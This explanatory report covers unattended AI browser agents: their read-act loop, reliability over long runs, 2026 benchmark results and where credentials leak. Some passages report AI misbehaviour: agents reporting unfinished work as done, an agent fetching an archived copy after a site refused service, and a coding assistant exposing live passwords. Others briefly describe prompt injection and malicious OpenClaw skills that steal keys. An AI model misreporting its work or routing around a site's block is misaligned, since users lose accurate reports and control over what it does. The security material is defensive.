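# Unattended AI browser agents: security and reliability over long runs

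## How an AI agent works in a browser while its user is away

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser by reading pages and choosing what to click, what to type and where to navigate. People use these agents for tasks like comparing products, booking travel or collecting the month's invoices from a supplier's website. The user can watch the agent work in a side panel, but the companies that sell these agents now also let users assign a task from a phone or schedule it to repeat every morning. The agent may then be using the user's accounts while the user is asleep or on a train. An unattended run is a stretch of work during which no one watches the agent's actions as they happen.

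### The cycle of reading and acting

A browser agent has two main parts. The model is the AI itself, which takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot click anything. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it pages, carries out its actions and applies checks. Together they go round the same loop many times:

1. The harness captures the current page, either as text with a list of the buttons and fields or as a screenshot.
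2. The harness sends this to the model, along with the user's request and a history of the earlier steps.
3. The model picks an action, such as clicking a particular button, typing words into a field or going to a web address.
4. The harness checks the action against its rules and performs it in the browser.
5. The page changes, the harness captures it again, and the loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or that it needs the user.

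The model and the browser can run on different machines. In auto browse, the agent feature of Google's Chrome browser, a model in the cloud chooses what to do, and the scrolling, clicking and typing happen on the user's device (9to5Google, 2026). Anthropic runs the loop for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on its own servers by default. When a task needs a browser on the user's computer, the servers reach it through an app on that computer.

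An agent can do some steps of an errand without using web pages. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it uses a browser, and it controls the user's whole screen only as a last resort. Fetching Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, while doing it through the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Screen control also relies on screenshots, so the model receives everything visible, including any private documents unrelated to the task.

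A model's context is the text and images available to it when it chooses its next action. Context has a size limit, and a run of several hours can fill it with old pages. Harnesses deal with this through compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic introduced compaction in the Claude apps in November 2025, summarizing earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit. If the summary omits a detail, the model no longer has it unless the harness supplies it again or the agent goes back to the page.

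The context also contains both the user's request and the text of every page the agent opens, which strangers wrote. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent takes text or images in outside content as instructions, against its user's wishes. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose.

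### Booking a hotel in six actions

Suppose a user wants two nights in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night, with free cancellation, and asks the agent to compare hotels and book one. The procedure in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* fits this errand well. Gemini, Google's model, first presents a plan, and nothing happens until the user reads it and clicks a start button. After that the run might go like this:

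1. The agent opens a booking site, and the harness sends the model a page with a search form.
2. It enters the city and the dates and submits the search. A list of hotels comes back.
3. It sets the filters for price and free cancellation, which shortens the list.
4. It opens the page of the first hotel and reads the total price and the cancellation deadline. Both are now in the context.
5. It opens a second hotel and reads the same details there. The comparison takes place in the model, so nothing on the page shows it.
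6. It selects a room at the second hotel and fills in the guest's name and email address.

A real run would need more turns of the loop than this, since one form can take several clicks. When the agent reaches the payment page, auto browse may hand the tab back to the user. Google lists financial transactions among the steps for the user to complete, along with accepting terms of service and creating accounts. Gemini is also meant to ask for confirmation before it submits web forms or sends messages. If the booking requires an account, Chrome's password manager can sign in for the agent with the user's permission, without giving the model the password.

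A user at their desk can enter the card details and click to resume the task in a minute, but a user on a plane will not see the request for hours, and the room may be gone by then.

### Where the browser runs

The browser an agent uses mostly determines what the agent can reach. Once a person has signed in to a site, the site treats that browser as signed in and does not require the password for each action. This state is called a login session, and the browser usually maintains it with a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores and sends back to the site. A browser profile is a separate set of logins, history, saved passwords and extensions within one browser. Many people have only one profile, which contains their email, bank and shopping logins.

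Some agents work in the user's own browser, including Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent opens a hidden tab in the Edge browser and works there while the user follows along through chat updates. The agent uses the user's existing login sessions, so the user doesn't have to set up accounts for it. The computer has to stay awake with the browser running.

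An agent's desktop app can also have its own browser. Anthropic added one to the Claude app in August 2026, and its *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* recommends it for work like gathering research or invoices while the user does something else. The browser starts with none of the user's logins. The user can copy them from another browser site by site or sign in as needed. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that any site the user signs in to stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. The browser therefore becomes less separate from the user's accounts as they sign in to more sites. OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app has a similar browser with its own browser state, and OpenAI points users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing profile.

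In the remaining arrangement, the browser runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI calls its version a cloud browser and says it can continue delegated tasks in the background. Google has a remote browser for Gemini Spark, its agent for longer and recurring tasks. The work continues after the user closes the laptop, but if a site asks for a login, the task stops until the user takes over and signs in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google then saves the cookies for future sessions, so the next run may not have to stop at that login.

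A single run can move between these places. If the user starts a Spark task in local Chrome and then shuts the computer, Spark may continue in the remote browser, where the user's Chrome logins are not available. If the preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one.

For Claude Cowork, "runs in the cloud" describes the agent's loop, not the browser. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run on Anthropic's servers, and users cannot switch back. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* requires the desktop app to be open on the user's computer whenever Claude uses a browser. Anthropic's guidance is inconsistent, because its article on the built-in browser makes an exception for people who prefer Claude in Chrome. Their session must be connected to a desktop, but the app may be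 closed.

### Starting a run from the desk, a phone or a schedule

The user types a request and can watch the agent's first steps. The run becomes unattended when the user walks away from the desk, which is easy to do without consciously deciding to leave the agent unsupervised.

Remote control means assigning or steering the agent's work from another device, usually a phone. In Anthropic's Dispatch, for example, which appeared in March 2026, the user writes to Claude in one continuous conversation on the phone, and Claude does the work on the user's desktop computer with the files, connectors and apps there. The computer has to be awake with the Claude app open. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Claude reports the outcome rather than every step, and notifies the user when the task is done or needs their consent.

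Dispatch's current role is less clear. Anthropic still describes it as running on the desktop, and *Get started with Claude Cowork*, also from Anthropic, still mentions it. But the Claude phone app has been able to start cloud sessions directly since July. Since the October change, someone who sends Claude a task from a phone is probably starting a cloud session.

Users host OpenClaw, an open-source agent, themselves. *OpenClaw lands on Android and iOS* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported at the end of June that the agent's phone apps pair with a gateway, the program that passes commands to the agent, and that the user runs this gateway on their own machine. Commands don't go through a provider's cloud, and the user has to keep the gateway running and protect it.

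The Chinese company Tencent has gone further in letting the user check on the agent remotely. Wu (2026), in *Tencent’s WorkBuddy adds remote control*, describes a feature that shows the computer's screen live on the user's phone and lets the user operate the computer by touch. For example, if an account is not logged in or an authorization has expired, the user can try to fix it from the phone.

Nobody needs to be present when a scheduled task starts. Spark accepts a time of day or an event, such as a delayed flight, as the trigger. Cowork's scheduled tasks run with no device online, but the rule about the desktop app still applies. If the laptop is off, a task set for three in the morning can use online connectors but will generally have no browser to use. Spark's remote browser does not have this limit, but Google says Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing,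 so a scheduled web task may have to wait for the user's answer.

All of this has changed quickly, so a test or news story may describe a setup that its maker has since replaced. Most of the Claude dates below come from Anthropic's release notes. The Spark date is that of the announcement, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode, for macOS |
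| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic adds scheduled tasks to Claude in Chrome |
| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic opens a preview of Cowork, which runs on the user's Mac |
| January 2026 | Google's auto browse appears in Chrome |
| 25 February 2026 | Cowork gains scheduled tasks |
| 17 March 2026 | Anthropic begins to roll out Dispatch |
| End of June 2026 | OpenClaw gets phone apps |
| 7 July 2026 | Cowork comes to the web and phones, with sessions on Anthropic's servers |
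| 30 July 2026 | Spark gains the use of the user's Chrome, first in the United States |
| 9 August 2026 | OpenAI closes ChatGPT Atlas |
| August 2026 | The Claude desktop app gets its own browser |
| 6 October 2026 | New Cowork tasks on individual plans move to the cloud |
| 29 October 2026 | Tencent adds remote control to WorkBuddy |

Availability still varies by country and device. When Google described Spark in August, the product as a whole was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Kanchwala reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that auto browse reached paying subscribers in India in October, on desktop and Android.

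Many of the published security tests concern Atlas, which OpenAI has shut down. The company combined it with the ChatGPT app and its coding agent, Codex, in a single desktop application. The test results can still show how an agent of this kind fails, but nobody can run Atlas today.

### What the user's absence changes

The agent runs the same loop whether or not anyone is watching, but when the user is away, nobody is there to notice that something looks wrong. Suppose the price filter in the hotel errand never took effect at the third action. A user at the screen might see hotels at 300 euros and step in. If the user is away, the agent may catch the problem itself when it reads the prices, or it may go on to compare the wrong hotels and choose among them. Google warns that Gemini can click the wrong button, or confirm that a task is done when it is not. If the agent wrongly reports that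 the errand is done, the user has no reason to check until the confirmation email fails to arrive.

Requests for consent also work differently when the user is away. The approval mode sets which actions wait for the user's consent. In Claude's manual mode, the agent pauses to ask, so the task stays unfinished until the user returns. In the automatic mode, a software check reviews most actions instead of a person, and another mode skips both the check and the request. Anthropic notes that a scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool that needed permission. Users can also allow a tool in advance for all scheduled runs. To keep the work from stopping, the user has to consent to actions before knowing what they will be. Google warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

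Afterwards, the user has to work out what happened. An action record lists, in time order, what the agent saw, did and was permitted to do, and the products supply parts of one. Spark lists the completed steps and the files it read or changed. Chrome puts an icon beside the sites in the browsing history that Gemini visited. Dispatch gives the user the outcome, and the user can open the session behind it for more detail. A list of visited sites would show that the agent visited both hotels' pages, but not which dates it entered or what the cancellation terms were at the time.

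## Deciding which long tasks an agent can be trusted to finish

An agent that nearly always picks the right next click can still be a poor choice for a task that takes several hundred clicks. Before leaving a task with an agent, a user needs some idea of how likely the agent is to finish it and how much harm a failure would do.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the task has n steps, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.5% per step, it completes a six-step task about 97% of the time and a 300-step task about 22% of the time.

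Agents can also notice a failed step and fix it. If the agent recovers from a share r of its failed steps, the probability of finishing rises to (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ. With two thirds of failed steps recovered, the 300-step errand succeeds about 61% of the time. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) describes a website-testing agent that recovered from 67% of failed steps by waiting and retrying up to three times, or by looking for the same button in another way.

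| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 99.5%, with two thirds of failures recovered | 95% | 85% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

To have a 95% chance of finishing 300 steps, an agent could make only one unrecovered error in about 5,850 steps.

Real runs don't follow this formula closely, partly because errors cluster. An agent that cannot operate one site's calendar will probably fail there every time and do fine elsewhere. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of agents on OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70% of single attempts. If every task had carried the same independent risk, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 35% of them. The actual figure was 61%, so the failures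 must have been concentrated in certain tasks. This is fairly good news for users, because they can find out which of their own tasks go wrong.

Errors also differ in whether the agent can undo them. It can leave the wrong hotel's page in a step or two, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. The agent must detect an error before it can recover from it. A missing button is obvious because it stops the run, but a misread price looks like any other price. The 67% recovery rate comes from obvious errors, so the 61% in the table is probably too high for a task that depends on reading figures correctly.

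### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most published scores are single-try success rates, the share of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt. To measure whether an agent succeeds consistently, researchers run each task several times and count only the tasks where every attempt succeeded. They call this pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. The similarly named pass@k counts the tasks where at least one attempt succeeded. It is useful when someone can review the results and keep the best one, which nobody does during an unattended run.

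An agent that can complete a task once may not complete it every time. One agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested, Agent S3 running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% in all ten. Consistency matters most for scheduled tasks. If a daily task succeeds 95% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it succeeds 30 days in a row is about 21%.

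The researchers then looked for the causes. Removing the randomness from the model's word choice made two agents more reliable and a third less so. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks Claude completed in all three attempts from 61% to 56%. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what would count as success, the GPT-5 agent's share rose from 45% to 58%. They took those criteria from the scoring scripts, which users don't have, but users can still state the currency, the dates, where to save the file and what to do if no hotel qualifies.

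On other kinds of work, newer models still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts on 54% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 31%. In another group, GPT-6 Astra's two rates were identical, which means it either succeeded in all three attempts at a task or failed in all three.

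An agent can be inconsistent even when its single-try score is close to the maximum. If it succeeds on 96% of attempts and its failures are independent, it will succeed three times in a row only about 88% of the time.

A user can also run trials, but a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds 74% of the time will still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A user needs 59 successes without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing more runs when results vary or mistakes are more serious, and setting the minimum acceptable result before the runs begin. A user who doesn't set a minimum first can talk themselves into accepting whatever the agent achieved.

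Trials should also measure more than the final result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between how consistent an agent's outcomes are, how consistent its path is, and how consistent its use of time and money is. If an agent takes a different path through a site each morning, last week's trial may not have covered today's path.

### Measuring success by the length of the task

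METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, rates a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a person takes to do the task. Unattended runs need a higher success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon at 80% success is roughly five times shorter than at 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a person about 24 minutes.

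If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). The actual gap is larger, as one would expect if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so that agents fail some short ones too.

Time horizons measured on programming tasks do not apply to browsing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that, as of March 2025, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, but about 50 times shorter for computer use, or a few minutes at most. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the current figures in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are still based mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

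The estimates are also least certain for long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that took eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of those 31.

### What the long tests of 2026 found

Short browser tasks are now close to solved. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best models score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Several leading models lose points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and lose none to browser actions. When they misread a value, they usually still report the work as done.

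Agents score lower on longer tests. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks on the live web, such as comparing products across shops or planning a trip, and many were developed from real browsing history. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks on a desktop computer, with its own copies of email, banking and chat sites. New messages can arrive during a task and change what the agent should do. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard adds results for later models. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), the newest test, has 32 everyday projects spread over 70 simulated web applications.

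| Test | Tasks | Length | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, April | 200 | Up to 100 steps, about 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 | An AI judge passes every item on a checklist, 6.1 items on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 44.5% |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, June | 108 | Median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person; up to 500 steps | The final state passes every checkpoint, 27 on average | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% |
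| Snorkel AI, later models | The same 108 | The same | The same | Claude Opus 5: 44.3% |
| Chua, December | 32 projects | Up to thousands of steps | Checks of final state and files, 195 criteria per project on average | No whole project; 38.5% of subtasks |

The best result on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled in about half a year, so any fixed limit on what agents can finish will soon be out of date. A single score is also less reliable than it looks, since another leaderboard entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting is 31.4%.

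A partial-credit score can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent finishes, so it helps to check which one is reported. The Claude Opus 5 run that finished 44.3% of tasks earned 77.7% partial credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, but that is partial credit on a subset of the tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. These scores also look like partial credit, since GPT-5.6 Sol earns 62.7% partial credit on Snorkel AI's leaderboard but finishes only 27.3% of tasks. Some errands are useful even when partly done, but an expense claim that meets 25 of 27 requirements may be rejected.

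Success falls as tasks grow in all of the long tests. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 98% of the easy tasks in Odysseys, 72% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones. In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. None of the models compared finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that few tests vary length alone.

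The evidence in Chua is cleaner because it comes from the same subtasks, scored the same way. Agents did substantially worse when the subtasks were part of a whole project than when they stood alone. Later stages of such a project depend on earlier decisions, computed values and files. The independent-steps formula leaves out this dependence, since it gives step 300 the same chance of success as step 3.

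The time a task takes a person is at best a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. For example, a pop-up that moves around the screen is easy for a person to close, but it can stop an agent that works from occasional screenshots.

Test scores can be too low or too high. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, because the scoring rejected a valid result or the task itself was broken. Agents are therefore somewhat better than such scores suggest. Other tests may overstate ability because they omit parts of real web use. Jang and colleagues left out tasks that need a login and designed theirs around reading and comparing, not buying or submitting forms. XLANG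 Lab's copied sites avoid the changing layouts and robot checks of the real web.

The Remote Labor Index provides broader evidence on long work by measuring how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, while the best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. The index measures the quality of delivered work, which a client can reject if it is bad. It does not test unattended browsing, where an agent may submit bad work before the user can review it.

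### Ordinary reasons a run fails

Inaccurate mouse clicks used to cause a large share of failures. In 2025 METR noted that they accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the original OSWorld paper. Among the genuine failures in Qian's audit, poor planning and a lack of checking outnumbered errors in carrying out actions. The models in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Agents can also lose track of instructions or go beyond them, which a later section covers, but many runs end for ordinary technical reasons.

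A site redesign can move or rename a button that the agent used last week. Pages also load in pieces, so an agent that acts too soon may try to click something that hasn't appeared yet. Pasupuleti and colleagues reduced timing failures from 25% to 5% by adding waits. Of the failures that remained, 42% involved content that arrived without the page reloading, and 35% involved long procedures in which dialog boxes reset themselves. They reported a 93% success rate, but they counted a test as successful if at least 80% of its steps worked. The rate was 71% when every step had to work. Even with identical code, results varied by 15% between runs, mainly because of network delays and machine startup times.

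The screen can also change while the model is working out its next action. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a travel site shows a moving advertisement. The agent locates the close button correctly, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

**Expired logins.** Many sites end a login session after a fixed time or a period without activity, so longer runs are more likely to be logged out. The agent then gets a sign-in page instead of the page it expected, such as a list of invoices, and anything entered in a half-completed form may be lost. If the site requires a code from the user's phone, the run stops until the user responds.

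**CAPTCHAs and blocked pages.** A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a site uses to keep programs out, so an unattended run may end there. Other sites refuse to serve the page. In the Odysseys tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded to a refusal by opening an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. That worked for a class schedule, but if the task were to find tonight's hotel prices, the answer would look fine and be out of date.

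**Time-outs and step limits.** Pasupuleti and colleagues needed browser sessions of 5 to 30 minutes, but the cloud services they first used cut programs off after 15 minutes or less. Only 12% of sessions completed, compared with 99% after they moved the browser work to machines with no time limit. Step limits can also stop an agent before it finishes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step limit on 39% of the Odysseys tasks, and in several of those runs it was still gathering information and had written nothing in the document the user wanted. With a limit of 200 steps, it finished far more tasks.

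Suppose the agent clicks "Pay" and the page hangs. The agent can't tell from the frozen page whether the site never received the order or accepted it but the confirmation got lost. If it clicks again, the user may end up with two bookings. Some sites give each order a unique number and discard duplicates, but the agent usually can't tell from the page whether a site does this. The agent should therefore retry when a button hasn't loaded, but not when the result of a payment is unclear. In that case, it should first check the list of orders or look for a confirmation email, and leave the matter to the user if neither settles it.

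### Sorting errands before leaving them

A user can judge a task by its length and by how easy the result is to check and to reverse. Length affects the odds of success. The number of sites and items, and how much later steps depend on earlier ones, are a better guide to length than the time a person would need. A result is easy to check if the user can compare it in a few minutes with something other than the agent's report. To judge how easy it is to reverse, the user can ask what would happen if the agent did the task wrongly or did it twice.

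Whether the agent's actions can be undone should usually count most. A long search with a 60% chance of success is fine to leave overnight if failure only wastes time. A transfer may take two minutes, but money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so even a 98% success rate is not very reassuring. Anthropic gives similar advice for screen control, recommending that users start with research or organizing. Its warning that complex tasks sometimes need a second try also matters here, because retrying is harmless only if the first attempt changed nothing.

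Comparing 20 hotels in Lisbon, with prices and cancellation terms in a spreadsheet, is a good task to give an unattended agent, provided the user checks the prices again before booking. The task may need well over 100 steps, but a mistake about one hotel does not spoil the other 19. The user can check the result by opening the pages for the three best candidates. The agent only reads pages and fills in the user's own file, so nothing needs reversing.

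Collecting the month's invoices from 20 suppliers is longer and requires logins. If the agent succeeds with each supplier 97% of the time, it has about a 54% chance of collecting all of them. On average it would miss fewer than one invoice, and the user can find the gap by comparing the files with a list of suppliers and the totals with a bank statement. Downloading an invoice also doesn't change anything at the supplier. The task is suitable for an unattended run if the user asks for a list of the suppliers where the agent failed and expects to sign in again at one or two of them.

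An expense claim for a business trip is a worse candidate. OSWorld 2.0 includes one in which the agent has to follow the employer's rules, match receipts to bank charges and respond to an email that arrives partway through. Agents did much of this but still submitted claims with wrong fields or missing documents. Each part depends on the ones before it, and checking the claim properly means going through the receipts again. The user may also have to explain a submitted claim to an employer. The sensible arrangement is for the agent to collect the receipts and draft the claim while the user is away, and for the user to check the amounts and submit it.

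## Choosing the accounts and passwords the agent can use

An agent that collects invoices from 20 suppliers needs access to 20 accounts. If it runs in the user's everyday browser, it will probably also have access to their email, bank and employer's systems, which it doesn't need for the task. The logins the user makes available limit the harm that a mistake or an attack can do during a run.

### What an agent can do without knowing a password

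A signed-in browser sends its session cookie with every request, so the site usually treats an agent's clicks as the user's own. The agent can then read messages, place orders and change settings without having the password. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that an agent attached to the user's own Chrome profile "can act as you" wherever that profile has access.

Withholding the password still helps a little, since some sites require it again before anyone can change the account's email address or see a full card number. But the session cookie needs protection too. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that it is enough to get into an account without the password or the second factor, such as a code from the user's phone.

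Email is the riskiest login to hand over. Most sites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link to the address on file, so anyone who can read that inbox can request a link and use it to choose a new password. Many sites also email their one-time codes. An agent with access to the inbox could get into every account that uses the address for recovery, unless the account also requires something outside the inbox, like an authenticator app or a physical security key. Even a connector that can only read mail is enough, because the link is in the message.

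Wider access to sensitive data lets an agent do more complex tasks but increases the damage from a security failure (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*). Users can sometimes get the benefit with much less access. For example, if the agent needs invoices that arrive by email, the user can automatically forward them to a second mailbox that no account uses for recovery, and give the agent access only to that mailbox.

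### Where a secret can end up

A secret can be a password, a one-time code, a cookie or an access token (a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password). A run can leave copies of a secret in several places.

The most direct way to give the agent a password is to type it into the task, but the model then has it for the rest of the conversation and could enter it on the wrong page. The password also stays in the chat history, where anyone who gets into the user's account with the provider can read it. When a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the account. OpenAI also shares some content with service providers, under confidentiality obligations.

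Screenshots can capture secrets that the user never typed, such as a recovery code on a settings page. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, everything visible in the tabs where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. In automatic mode, the software check on Claude's actions can also use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. The article gives no time limit for keeping that copy. OpenAI takes screenshots of the agent's virtual browser window, but not while the user has taken over to sign in. Magic Mirror Security, a vendor that summarizes OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI keeps screenshots and action logs from ChatGPT's agent mode until the user deletes the chat, then removes them within 90 days. After a chat is deleted, the agent's screenshots may take three times as long to clear as ordinary messages.

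If the browser runs on the provider's servers, the session cookies are stored there too. They work until the site ends the session, which may happen after minutes at a bank or months at a shop. OpenAI's settings let the user clear the cloud browser's data for one site or all sites. Google's agent can leave browsing data in both the local and the remote browser, so a user who wants to remove it has to check both.

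Action records usually contain less, but other people may be able to open them. Anthropic saves Claude's side-panel sessions to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices, so a family member who shares the user's tablet might read them. Even a list of visited web addresses can contain a secret. A GitLab advisory describes an earlier version of OpenClaw's Mac app that put the gateway's token and password into the address of its dashboard. The dashboard then stored the token in the browser, where scripts on the page could read it. OpenClaw has since fixed this.

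Some agents also have a saved memory that carries information from one task to the next, so a detail can outlast the chat it came from. Anthropic never saves certain information to Claude's memory, including government ID and financial account numbers, and by default it leaves out topics like health. Its published examples of what is never saved don't mention passwords. Users can view, edit and delete what Claude remembers, so it is worth checking the memory after a task that involved anything private.

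Self-hosted agents keep most of their credentials in files on the host computer. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that anything in the agent's folder may contain secrets. The folder holds gateway tokens, WhatsApp credentials, details of the user's accounts with AI providers, and transcripts of past sessions, which can include passwords the user pasted. OpenClaw masks secrets it recognizes in logs and transcripts, but it leaves users to delete old logs and transcripts, which may otherwise remain for years.

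OpenClaw recommends file permissions that keep other accounts on the computer out of the folder. These permissions don't stop malware running under the user's own account. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't protect against malware while the user is logged in.

### How attackers have collected OpenClaw's credentials

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, had found a case of this kind. An infostealer, a type of malware that copies logins and files from a computer, had taken a victim's OpenClaw folder. The malware collected files with promising types and folder names, and had no feature specific to OpenClaw.

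The stolen files included the gateway token, a private key that identifies the user's device, and the agent's instructions and memory files. With the token, an attacker could connect to the victim's agent if its network port was open to the internet, or impersonate the victim's device in requests to the gateway. With the private key, an attacker could sign messages as that device. Hudson Rock thinks the memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events. It describes one victim and reports no use of the stolen data. The case shows that ordinary malware already picks up these files, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

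Attackers have also deliberately targeted OpenClaw's credentials. OpenClaw users can install add-ons, called skills, from a public registry named ClawHub. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers first found 341 malicious skills there, and that by February the count had passed 800, about a fifth of the registry. These are counts of malicious skills, not victims. The attackers mainly targeted a file in which OpenClaw kept the user's keys as plain text, and every installed skill could read it. Auth0, which sells login technology, argues that encrypting the file would not fix the problem and that agents should receive limited, delegated permissions instead. The argument is persuasive for skills, because a skill that needs a key must receive it in usable form even if the file is encrypted.

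The Cloud Security Alliance also found OpenClaw's tokens and keys in unencrypted files and recommended storing them in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. OpenClaw's current documentation lists a database file as the location of many of these credentials, but still advises users to assume that anyone with access to the disk can access the data. In versions before 2026.3.22, someone with permission only to read the gateway's settings could obtain credentials contained in the web addresses stored there, a flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-35644* (2026) rates as high severity.

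Credentials can leak without any attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected the computer's stored settings instead, and exposed live passwords. The assistant was not a browser agent, but many desktop agents can now both browse and read files. A user who gives an agent a folder of invoices should check the folder for passwords first.

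### Five ways to give an agent access

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Cost in an unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The everyday browser profile | Very little, apart from sites the agent's own rules exclude | Every account signed in there, and possibly an unlocked password manager | Almost no setup, but the computer must stay awake and an expired login can stop the run |
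| A separate profile | Accounts the user never opens in that profile | The accounts the user does open there, and local files if malware gets in | One sign-in per site; nobody is there to renew an expired login |
| A cloud browser with stored logins | The user's own browser and computer | Live sessions on the provider's servers | Works with the laptop off, until a login expires |
| A password manager that fills the fields | The password, and with some products the one-time code | The account itself after sign-in | Can renew a login, but may need the user's approval first |
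| The user signs in personally | The password, if the agent captures nothing meanwhile | The account itself until the session ends | Stops at every login until the user responds |

The user's everyday browser profile is tempting for remote work because their accounts are already signed in. OpenClaw uses an isolated browser by default, but it also offers two ways to use the user's real Chrome. In one, Chrome displays a permission prompt the first time the agent connects, so someone has to be at the computer. The other uses an extension, which has no such prompt and works from a phone with nobody at the computer. OpenClaw recommends the extension when the user is away and needs existing logins. The extension can be limited to a group of selected tabs, though OpenClaw recommends access to all ordinary tabs for a newly connected personal browser.

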